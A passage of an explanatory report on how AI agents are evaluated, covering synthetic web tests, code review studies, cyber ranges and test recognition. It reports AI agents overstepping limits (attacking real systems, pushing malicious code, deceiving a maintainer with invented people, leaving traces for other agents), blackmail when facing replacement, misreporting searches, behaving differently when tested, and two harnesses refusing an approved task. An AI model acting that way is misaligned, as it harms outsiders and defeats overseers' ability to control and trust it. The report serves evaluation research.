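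This restores several things that WebArena's five sites or a set of recorded pages lack. The agent has to find the right site itself, and it can move between sites without encountering an obviously fake address. In Google's tests, such addresses made the model suspect an evaluation. The agent can also press the final button, which ClawBench has to block. Google can also plant hostile instructions anywhere on a page, such as in an image or a label meant for screen readers, to see whether they hijack the agent. Doing that on live sites would endanger other visitors.

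But a generated site contains only what its makers thought to include. The real YouTube changes without notice, carries material added by millions of users, and depends on outside services for things like payment. A bot check depends partly on where a visitor comes from and how it behaves, and a simulated check would have to imitate rules that the real check's owner keeps secret. The critics may also make the sites too good by finding script errors, mislabelled buttons and badly placed elements and sending them back for repair. Agents on the real web have to cope with these faults.

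The synthetic web is therefore a good place to find failures. If an agent obeys a hostile instruction there, Google learns of a weakness without anyone getting hurt. A high success rate is harder to interpret. Google could check how well it carries over to real sites by running a few hundred harmless tasks on both generated and real sites and comparing the results by type of site.

### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

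For code, the sandbox already contains the real project but lacks the maintainer who decides whether a change goes in. METR (2026) measured how much that absence matters on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked for flaws. It hired four active maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 AI-written repairs on 95 of the tasks, including 265 that had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code.

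The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI repairs that passed the automatic tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. METR had slipped in 47 human-written repairs that these projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of them, so METR divided every AI acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a 34% acceptance rate would become a score of 50%. On average, the five models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests after the adjustment, and 35 points lower without it.

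Some of the rejected repairs were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, and METR expects that better prompting would solve many such problems. Others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the bug at all, although the tests had passed. When the bug is still there, the test score has overstated what the agent can do.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise the code after a review. But METR also helped them by telling the maintainers not to require new tests with each repair. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores. METR treats this as weak evidence, because the difference falls to about 4 points a year and is not statistically significant if the analysis includes only the leading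 models.

The tests seem to have rarely rejected valid solutions here. For 27 tasks, maintainers also reviewed repairs that had failed the tests, and they found a wrongly rejected solution in one task. But OpenAI warns that tests from real projects can be too strict, because programmers write them to check one particular change, not every possible solution.

Public tests also become less reliable as their tasks or solutions end up in training data. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this increasing contamination as a reason. A model that remembers a repair can pass the test and still be unable to fix a new bug, so a higher score may no longer mean that models have become more useful to maintainers.

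### Developers with and without AI

Even AI-written code that a maintainer would accept may not save time. METR tested this between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. Those scores would hardly have led anyone to predict the slowdown that the trial found when experts worked with a model on familiar code. One reason for the difference, suggested by METR's earlier test on its own code, is that people who know a project work much faster than outsiders, so an assistant can save them much less time.

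METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and the same basic design. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include no effect.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that he thought would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The trial therefore lost people and tasks for which AI probably helps most,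 and METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than it estimated.

Some problems also arose after the random assignment. One developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so it was unclear how much time to count for each task.

The 2025 slowdown is thus a poor guide to 2026, and the second trial doesn't provide a reliable newer estimate. It also shows that direct tests get harder to run as a tool becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it. The comparison group then shrinks just when the answer matters most. METR is considering higher pay, shorter trials and fixed tasks that everyone has to complete. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would probably drive away even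 more of those who are enthusiastic about AI.

A survey is cheaper, and METR (2026) has since asked people how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work around March 2026. METR calls surveys a flawed complement to other evidence because respondents struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

### Finding the cause in the logs

When an agent scores lower in real use than in a sandbox, either it did worse or one of the scores was wrong. Researchers can often tell which from a record of the agent's steps, but not from the final scores alone. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, recommend examining everything the agent received, did and submitted, along with the grader's decision.

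The paper's main example is τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer. The agent must follow the airline's written policy and make changes in a database. On average, the 13 models examined succeeded five times out of five on 20.8% of the tasks.

The researchers first searched the logs for tasks that almost every agent failed, particularly those on which stronger models did relatively worse. A stronger model should rarely do worse on a fair task, so this pattern suggests a fault in the test. Two language models then read the instructions, the log and the expected answer, without being told the grade, and judged whether the agent deserved to pass. Finally, the researchers checked every task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50. The expected answer contradicted the airline's policy in nine tasks, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and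 the database or the grader was wrong in eight. Without these tasks, the average score was 40.0%.

Removing tasks that nearly everyone fails will always raise the average, so the increase alone doesn't show that the tasks were faulty. The evidence for that is the manual check, which has some independent support, since a team at Amazon had reviewed the same tasks separately and agreed on 41 of the 50. The language models were less reliable. They flagged 35 and 33 tasks, including many that the researchers considered sound. A company that relied only on the models would have removed good tasks and ended up with a different score.

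Kirgis and colleagues then searched the logs of the 25 sound tasks for problems that could arise in real use. In 13 of these tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the rules, for example by asking for a refund that the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. The sandbox score could therefore mislead even though the grading was correct. GPT-4 Turbo would probably do worse than its score at an airline whose customers push harder than the simulated ones, and the airline could use the reweighting formula to estimate by how much. Only a trial with real customers would show whether they use the same arguments as the simulated ones.

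Logs can also reveal successes that won't carry over. Kirgis and colleagues cite web agents that found a test's answers in a public dataset, and coding agents that read the later, repaired version of a project in its version history. Neither shortcut will exist when the problem is new. Some failures, on the other hand, come from the sandbox itself. Installing some missing software raised the score on one cybersecurity test by 10%.

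Whether a problem counts as a grading error or a failure to transfer can depend on what the score is meant to measure. Suppose an agent reaches its text limit halfway through a task. The score is wrong if it's meant to show the best the model can do. If it's only meant to describe the model under that limit, it's correct but may not apply to a company that allows ten times as much text. The first step in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) is therefore for researchers to state what they want to learn from the logs.

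Researchers can learn from a WebArena log that an agent misread a page or that a script rejected a correct answer. Even with better software, they can't learn from it how the agent would have handled a bot check, because the test site didn't have one.

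## Open networks: from closed cyber ranges to live systems and the internet

The usual sandbox for computer networks is a *cyber range*, a simulated network for practising or testing attack and defence. An agent tries to move through the network, for instance to reach protected data, and researchers record how far it gets.

A cyber range contains computers, accounts and deliberate weaknesses, but it usually lacks people. A company's real network has security staff who look for intruders and cut them off, and ordinary users who choose bad passwords and open attachments. It also depends on outsiders, such as the volunteers who maintain the free software it runs. The internet around it keeps changing, so a weakness may be gone a day later.

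These omissions don't all bias a result in the same direction. An attack is easier when nobody is defending, but it can be harder when there are no users to trick. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* that most real breaches involve things like stolen passwords and tricked users.

### A 32-step attack with nobody watching

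The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a company's network. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates this would take people 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

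Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The result also depends on the token limit, because AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) and Mythos Preview was still making progress up to that point.

Mythos Preview failed on another AISI range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence of how it would handle industrial equipment. A newer version of Mythos solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts in May, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to finish one of the ranges, according to AISI.

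AISI limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended company networks that the attacker can already get into. Its ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and the agents weren't penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The newer results have the same limit, since AISI still described the ranges in May as small, undefended networks.

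Even a modest chance of detection at each step could greatly reduce an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent always completes the 32 steps when nobody interferes, but a defender has an independent 5% chance of noticing and stopping it at each step. The agent then finishes only 19% of the time (0.95³²). The 5% is invented, and an agent with a reason to avoid detection might well act less conspicuously than it did on the range. The real figure can't be estimated from AISI's results because nobody on the range was trying to detect the agent.

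In April, AISI planned to build ranges with monitoring and real-time response to intruders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends tests with active defenders. Such ranges would be harder, but their results would still depend on how closely the simulated defenders resembled real ones.

### A live university network

Lin and colleagues tested agents on a live network. A large research university let them look for weaknesses in its computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each and asked them for at least ten hours of work. The agents and the professionals worked from the same kind of virtual machine.

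Some agents ran in existing harnesses, such as OpenAI's Codex and the research harness CyAgent. Others ran in ARTEMIS, which Lin and colleagues wrote for the study. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to helper agents, several of which can work at once, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before reporting it. The researchers ran ARTEMIS once with GPT-5 in every role and once with a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both runs lasted 16 hours, but they counted only the first ten.

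Each confirmed weakness earned points for the difficulty of finding and exploiting it, plus between one and eight points for its severity.

| Tester | Findings reported | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals (lowest to highest) | 3 to 13 | 75% to 100% | 25.4 to 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
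| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The version of ARTEMIS that used several models came second overall, behind one professional and ahead of nine. Its rank depended little on the scoring formula, since it also came second on severity alone and third on either difficulty or the number of valid findings. Three other harnesses found nothing. Two refused the task, and the third stalled while still surveying the network.

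False reports were the agents' clearest weakness. Of the professionals' 71 reports, 69 were valid, compared with 15 of the 22 from the two ARTEMIS runs. In one false report, ARTEMIS claimed to have logged in with a default password because the server had replied "OK", but the server had only sent it back to the login page. The score does not penalize such mistakes, although somebody has to check every report.

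ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour with GPT-5 and $59 with several models. Lin and colleagues put the cost of a professional at $60 an hour, based on the average US salary. The version with several models, which beat nine professionals, therefore cost about as much per hour as one professional. The GPT-5 version beat five and was wrong in nearly half of its reports. None of these figures includes the cost of the people who supervised the agents.

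The study also included a closed test on Cybench, a set of self-contained hacking puzzles. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of them in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance, so a company choosing between the two on these results would have had no reason to prefer ARTEMIS. On the live network, however, GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. Each combination had only one live run, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A plausible reason for the gap is that ARTEMIS helps a model plan and keep track of a long job, which a short puzzle hardly requires. CyAgent stopped after less than two hours on the university's network.

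In further trials, Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four weaknesses that people had found and it had missed. With these hints, ARTEMIS found each weakness at least once. It could therefore carry out the attacks, which suggests that its main difficulty on the live network was recognising where to try them.

Some differences between ARTEMIS and the professionals came from ordinary software. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness through a graphical remote-control page that ARTEMIS struggled to operate. On an older server, the professionals gave up when their browsers refused to load the page, but ARTEMIS, which used text commands, got in. This advantage would not have appeared on a cyber range without old equipment.

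But this direct test also lacked realistic defenders. The university's IT staff knew about it and approved actions that they would normally have blocked, so the study is better evidence about finding weaknesses among thousands of real machines than about evading defenders. The test was also shorter than real security tests, which usually take one to two weeks. It used models from 2025, so it can't show how much of Mythos Preview's success on AISI's range would carry over to a live network. Lin and colleagues plan to build runnable replicas of the environment, which would make a paired test possible.

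### Agents that strangers can write to

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose work was largely dealing with people. The university network also had real users, but the agents there weren't meant to deal with them. The six agents in *Agents of Chaos* had email accounts, access to a chat server, persistent memory and wide control over their own virtual machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, all in the OpenClaw harness. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make them misbehave.

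Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it. The agents did most of what these people asked, which led to many of the failures. One agent gave a researcher who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another refused a direct request for a Social Security number in an email, but sent the number when the researcher asked for the text of the email.

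In another case, a researcher asked an agent to keep a made-up password secret and to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. It wiped its own email setup, with her approval but without asking its owner, and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

The effects also spread beyond the laboratory. The agent's owner asked it for a post about the previous day, and it described the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The next day, the researchers heard that another agent had put the first one on a public list of "arrests" for stealing credentials.

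Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which attempts to cause trouble failed. The researchers kept looking for whatever would break the agents, and one case is enough to prove that a weakness exists. They weren't trying to estimate how often agents fail, and nobody could calculate a rate from cases found this way.

The agents were also less independent than one would expect from the set-up, because people started most of the agents' actions and scheduled tasks often failed to run. The study is therefore better evidence of how agents respond to strangers than of what they do on their own initiative.

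### An evaluation with the internet switched on

AISI got evidence about the second question by accident. From 25 to 28 July 2026, it ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges, one existing and one new, to compare the ranges. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it let the agents use the internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the most the models could do.

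Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept it. It also wrote directly to other people to persuade them to run harmful programs, and tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on people being careful.

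AISI concludes that the agents were trying to solve the challenge. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made it look impossible to solve within the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went beyond the task in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. According to OpenAI, the agents had permission to attack only the simulated networks, but nobody had told them what they could and couldn't do with the internet. AISI says it hadn't previously been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions.

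According to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), some critics thought AISI obviously shouldn't have given the models open internet access. Others objected to calling the models "rogue", since evaluators who set a hacking task shouldn't be surprised by hacking. That is a reasonable argument against inferring malice from the logs, but the maintainer was not part of the task, and the agent still tried to deceive him, even though it was only trying to finish its assignment.

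There were only a few events, and the conditions differed from those in which companies release these models. AISI doesn't yet know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It has no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

Still, the runs produced a kind of result that a closed range can miss. A range records how many steps an agent completes, but it can't record an attempt to deceive a maintainer unless the range includes a maintainer. The formula that reweights success by type of case doesn't capture such behavior either, because it only predicts how often the agent completes its task. It would predict a 100% success rate for an agent that completed every task, even if the agent harmed an outsider each time.

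AISI had already seen a hint of this in its other tests. On 21 July, four days before the runs began, it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In a closed test, cheating makes the score unreliable. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

### Runs that leave traces for one another

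The ten runs are also a poor basis for estimating a rate because they were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. The messages explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left there, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol also reused an access credential that another company's agent had left in public.

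If the runs were independent, 10 out of 122 would suggest that about 8% of runs go wrong in this way, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%, and another 122 runs would almost certainly contain several more. If instead one run started the behaviour and the other nine built on what it left behind, the best estimate of the chance that a run starts it would be 1 in 122. A new batch of 122 runs, with nothing left on the internet from earlier runs, would then have a 37% chance of not showing the behaviour. The truth is probably between these extremes, because AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity and describes the rest as a handful of related actions.

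The traces also weaken comparisons between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's count might have been lower if it had run before Mythos 5 or on its own. Similarly, in RAND's tests, one model saved time and money by using the progress another model had already made on the same target. A researcher who didn't know this would have overestimated the later model.

Researchers can't reset the internet between runs as they can a closed range. AISI had to ask GitHub to help remove what the agent had left, and material that other people or programs have copied may be impossible to remove. To keep trials on an open network independent, researchers would at least have to use new accounts for each run and search for traces of earlier runs before starting it.

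### What a direct test costs outsiders

When an agent fails on an open network, someone who never agreed to take part may have to deal with it, whereas in a sandbox the researchers only lose a run. In AISI's case, a maintainer had to review malicious code and resist pressure from invented people, and a member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment.

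This limits how many direct tests researchers can justify. If agents acted against outsiders in 8% of runs, as they did in AISI's evaluation, the roughly 300 runs needed to rule out a 1% rate would include about 25 such cases. The higher the rate, the more harm the test does, and researchers don't know the rate in advance.

Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by getting the university's permission. A researcher watched each agent throughout and could stop it, and the IT staff monitored the network. No agent left the approved part of the network. This arrangement protects outsiders well, but it makes the test less realistic, since the IT staff have to know about it and can't react as they would to a real intruder.

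After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It was ready to resume most testing about two months later, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026). By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. In August it had decided to stop allowing internet access by default and to require staff to justify each exception, which in effect moved it back towards closed tests.

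AI companies have made similar changes. Anthropic reviewed its own evaluation runs and found four incidents in tests that were supposed to be offline. It also stopped external cyber testing of unreleased models for several weeks. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes the new safeguard, a program that checks for attempts to break out of a test or for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI said it would assess outside testers' requests to enable internet access, according to CyberScoop.

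Cutting a range off from the internet probably makes capability tests only modestly less realistic. AISI gave agents internet access mainly so that they could download tools, and a range can hold copies of common tools. Without internet access, an agent may still look less capable than it would be in an attacker's hands, because it can't look up newly published vulnerabilities. The absence of defenders in the range makes it look more capable. Nobody has measured either error, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

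The loss is larger when researchers want to learn how agents treat outsiders. If a monitor stops every suspicious action, they learn that the agent tried something but not what would have happened next. For instance, they wouldn't have learned that the maintainer would refuse the code, or that later agents would pick up what an earlier one had left. ClawBench has the same limitation when it blocks an agent's final order.

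Researchers can reproduce some of this in simulation once they know what to look for and think to include a maintainer. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Researchers can repeat these tests hundreds of times from a clean start without involving a real maintainer, so the tests are much better suited than the July runs to estimating how often such attacks happen.

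Closed ranges are less realistic than live networks, but they are safer, and that seems worth the loss for most cyber tests, particularly when the models are new and their developers' filters are off. Testing on a live network still makes sense when its owner has agreed and can stop the agent at once. These tests don't cover how an agent treats strangers on the open internet, because researchers can't ask everyone it might contact for permission. Simulated strangers are the obvious substitute, provided that agents treat them as they would real people.

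## Whether agents behave the same when they take the setting to be real

*Test recognition* is a model's inference, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Even a sandbox that copies every page, file and person in the target setting can prompt this inference, for instance through the kind of task the agent is given. An agent that suspects a test may treat a simulated maintainer differently from a real one, so researchers may not be measuring how it behaves otherwise.

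Take a model that misbehaves in 2% of the runs it takes for tests and 20% of the runs it takes for real. (These numbers are invented.) If it recognises a share *r* of the test runs, then

$$\text{measured rate} = 2\% \times r + 20\% \times (1 - r)$$

| Share of test runs recognised | Measured misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 3.8% |
| 100% | 2% |

If the model takes every case in real use to be real, it misbehaves 20% of the time there, regardless of its test results. A successor that recognised 90% of tests instead of 50% would look almost three times as safe in tests but misbehave just as often with users.

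Throwing out the runs in which the model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem either, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Suppose it recognises the test in 80 of 100 runs but says so in only 40. Of the 60 runs left, it recognised the test in 40 and took the setting to be real in 20, so the measured rate is 8%, still less than half the true rate.

### How often models recognise tests

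Whether agents appear to behave the same when they take the setting to be real depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a fresh copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts from the same model came from tests. It classified as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of ordinary tests, and 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Typical signs of a test were exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

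But GPT-5.2 rarely raised the subject on its own. In alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, it wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated for alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of tests. This second measure counts only what a model writes down unprompted, whereas the first shows what it can tell when asked, and the share that matters in the formula could lie anywhere between them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such statements extremely rare in its own tests, but considers it likely that models sometimes notice they are being tested without saying so.

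A third method is to examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on this activity in six models. The classifiers all distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models therefore hold some information about the difference, though they may not use it.

An agent can also search for clues about whether its setting is real. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox whose only outside connection was to language models. They told it to find out as much as it could about how and why it had been deployed. The agent found AISI's name in network settings and security certificates, and worked out an employee's full name from a username. A single request returned the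 names of over a thousand models that AISI had fine-tuned, and the agent used them to reconstruct a timeline of the institute's research. It concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation.

After each round, the researchers tried to close the gaps, but the agent found other routes to the same information. The researchers had asked the agent to investigate, so the experiment shows what an agent can discover. An agent busy with another task might never look. Removing every clue may not work, because AISI points out that an empty environment itself suggests a test. Google's synthetic web instead surrounds the agent with plausible sites at real addresses.

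### Whether recognition changes what they do

The best-known evidence that agents behave differently when they take the setting to be real comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Claude Opus 4 handled email at a fictional company and learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In one version, Anthropic asked the model to first consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs in which it said it was being evaluated. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real deployments at the time, according to passages reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

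This looks a lot like the invented example, except that the model sorted the runs itself. Perhaps it reasoned more carefully in some runs, which made it both more suspicious of the story and less willing to blackmail anyone. The split would then appear even if the suspicion had no effect on the blackmail.

To test this, researchers have to vary a model's suspicion that it is being tested and keep everything else the same. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, did this with OpenAI in September 2025. They had trained OpenAI's o3 to stop breaking rules covertly, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also reasoned more often about being tested. Inserting or removing such reasoning changed the rate of covert actions, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), so part of the apparent improvement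 may have come from recognising the tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in a follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites contrary evidence from Knecht and colleagues (2026), who inserted and removed the same kind of reasoning in openly available models and found at most small effects on their answers. It also cites a 2025 study by Abdelnabi and Salem in which the effects differed between models in both direction and size. So a company can't apply a general correction to a score and has to run the experiment on its own model.

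Recognising a test also does not always make the result a poor forecast of real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If a request would seem like a test to the model wherever it appeared, and real users make it equally often, the model will be just as suspicious in real use. If the invented model had also taken 90% of real cases for tests, the measured 3.8% would have been the right forecast. AISI uses transcripts of its staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to tell the two kinds of suspicion apart.

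Developers have begun to compare safety tests with deployment in the reports they publish with new models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the model Beam mentioned being tested about as often in safety tests as on deployment prompts, except in attempts to trick it into breaking its rules. In those cases it sometimes stated what the user was trying to do, which its developers think may help it resist. The check covers only what the model writes, so how often Beam suspects a test without saying so could still differ between tests and deployment.

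One outside evaluator was stricter and declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation, according to a 2026 Anthropic document cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). That seems the right decision if nobody can tell whether recognising the evaluation made the model look more or less aligned.

### Real systems taken for a simulation

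Models also mistake real settings for simulated ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of these runs, across three incidents, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Each model had to find secret information on a fictional target's machine. The models were told in the prompt that the environment was simulated and had no internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access open.

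The three models judged their situations differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company's system was real, assumed that it belonged to the exercise, and attacked it in all four runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. It wrote that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay", but then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Fifteen real systems installed the package.
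- An internal research model lost contact with its target, spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and decided that it was a replica. It broke into another organisation's system, and stopped once it recognised a real company.

In July, Anthropic largely accepted what the models had said and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September, it withdrew that judgement, added a fourth incident, and wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

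Anthropic's new evidence came partly from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run on its own. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan, then let it continue. With stronger signs of a real system, the model said that the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. Yet it took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of cases either way.

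Here the model's behaviour hardly changed even though its stated belief changed a great deal, which is good evidence that what a model says about its situation need not drive what it does. Mythos 5 stopped uploading the package by its original route only after a flat statement that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of the continuations.

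The other two models responded to different things. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which the research model had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so the good outcome in the original run may have been luck. It backed off every time when Anthropic inserted text into its reasoning saying the situation was real, and never when the text said "simulation". For Opus 4.7, evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a banner saying that access was not permitted reduced how often it acted against the site from 69% to 23%. Asking each model whether it thought the target was real would have been a poor way to predict which would stop.

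These replays also have a weakness, because they start in the middle of a transcript and a model may carry on with what it was doing. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when given immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when given three turns earlier.

Anthropic then rebuilt the situation as a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or planting a malicious package, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. An automated auditor was trying to provoke such actions, so a fixed environment would probably have produced lower rates. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly saying that the environment was simulated.

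Here, recognising that the setting wasn't real may have produced some misbehaviour that wouldn't occur in real use, whereas in the invented example it hid misbehaviour. But the results can be dismissed as harmless only if the models reliably recognise a real system when they reach one. When Anthropic replayed the research model's long deliberation about the internet, the model wrongly concluded "simulation" 75% of the time. Many training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suspects that this biases its models towards the same conclusion whenever they are unsure.

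### Tests made from real conversations

One way to make a model less likely to recognise a test is to build the test from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarises a method for doing this that Williams and colleagues developed. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model writes the next response, and a grading model checks it for known kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI uses the share of bad responses to forecast how often the model will misbehave in real use.

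GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. Williams and colleagues also used two measures based on the model's written reasoning, and both gave rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic.

OpenAI can check the forecasts by applying the same graders to real conversations after release, which few safety tests allow. Across several GPT-5 models, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When a behaviour's rate had changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of comparable cases, against 54% for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, replay did no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, largely because many of them did.

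The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later measured 35.2. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the software used for the replay and the software that runs ChatGPT. A forecast can therefore be wrong by a factor of 21 even when the test is about as hard to recognise as real use.

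Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and reach other systems. OpenAI had a second model simulate the result of each action, using the original transcript, a copy of the code as it was at the time, past tool results and read-only access to network services. When GPT-5.4 was asked to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model had none of these resources, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. A more capable model might still tell the two apart.

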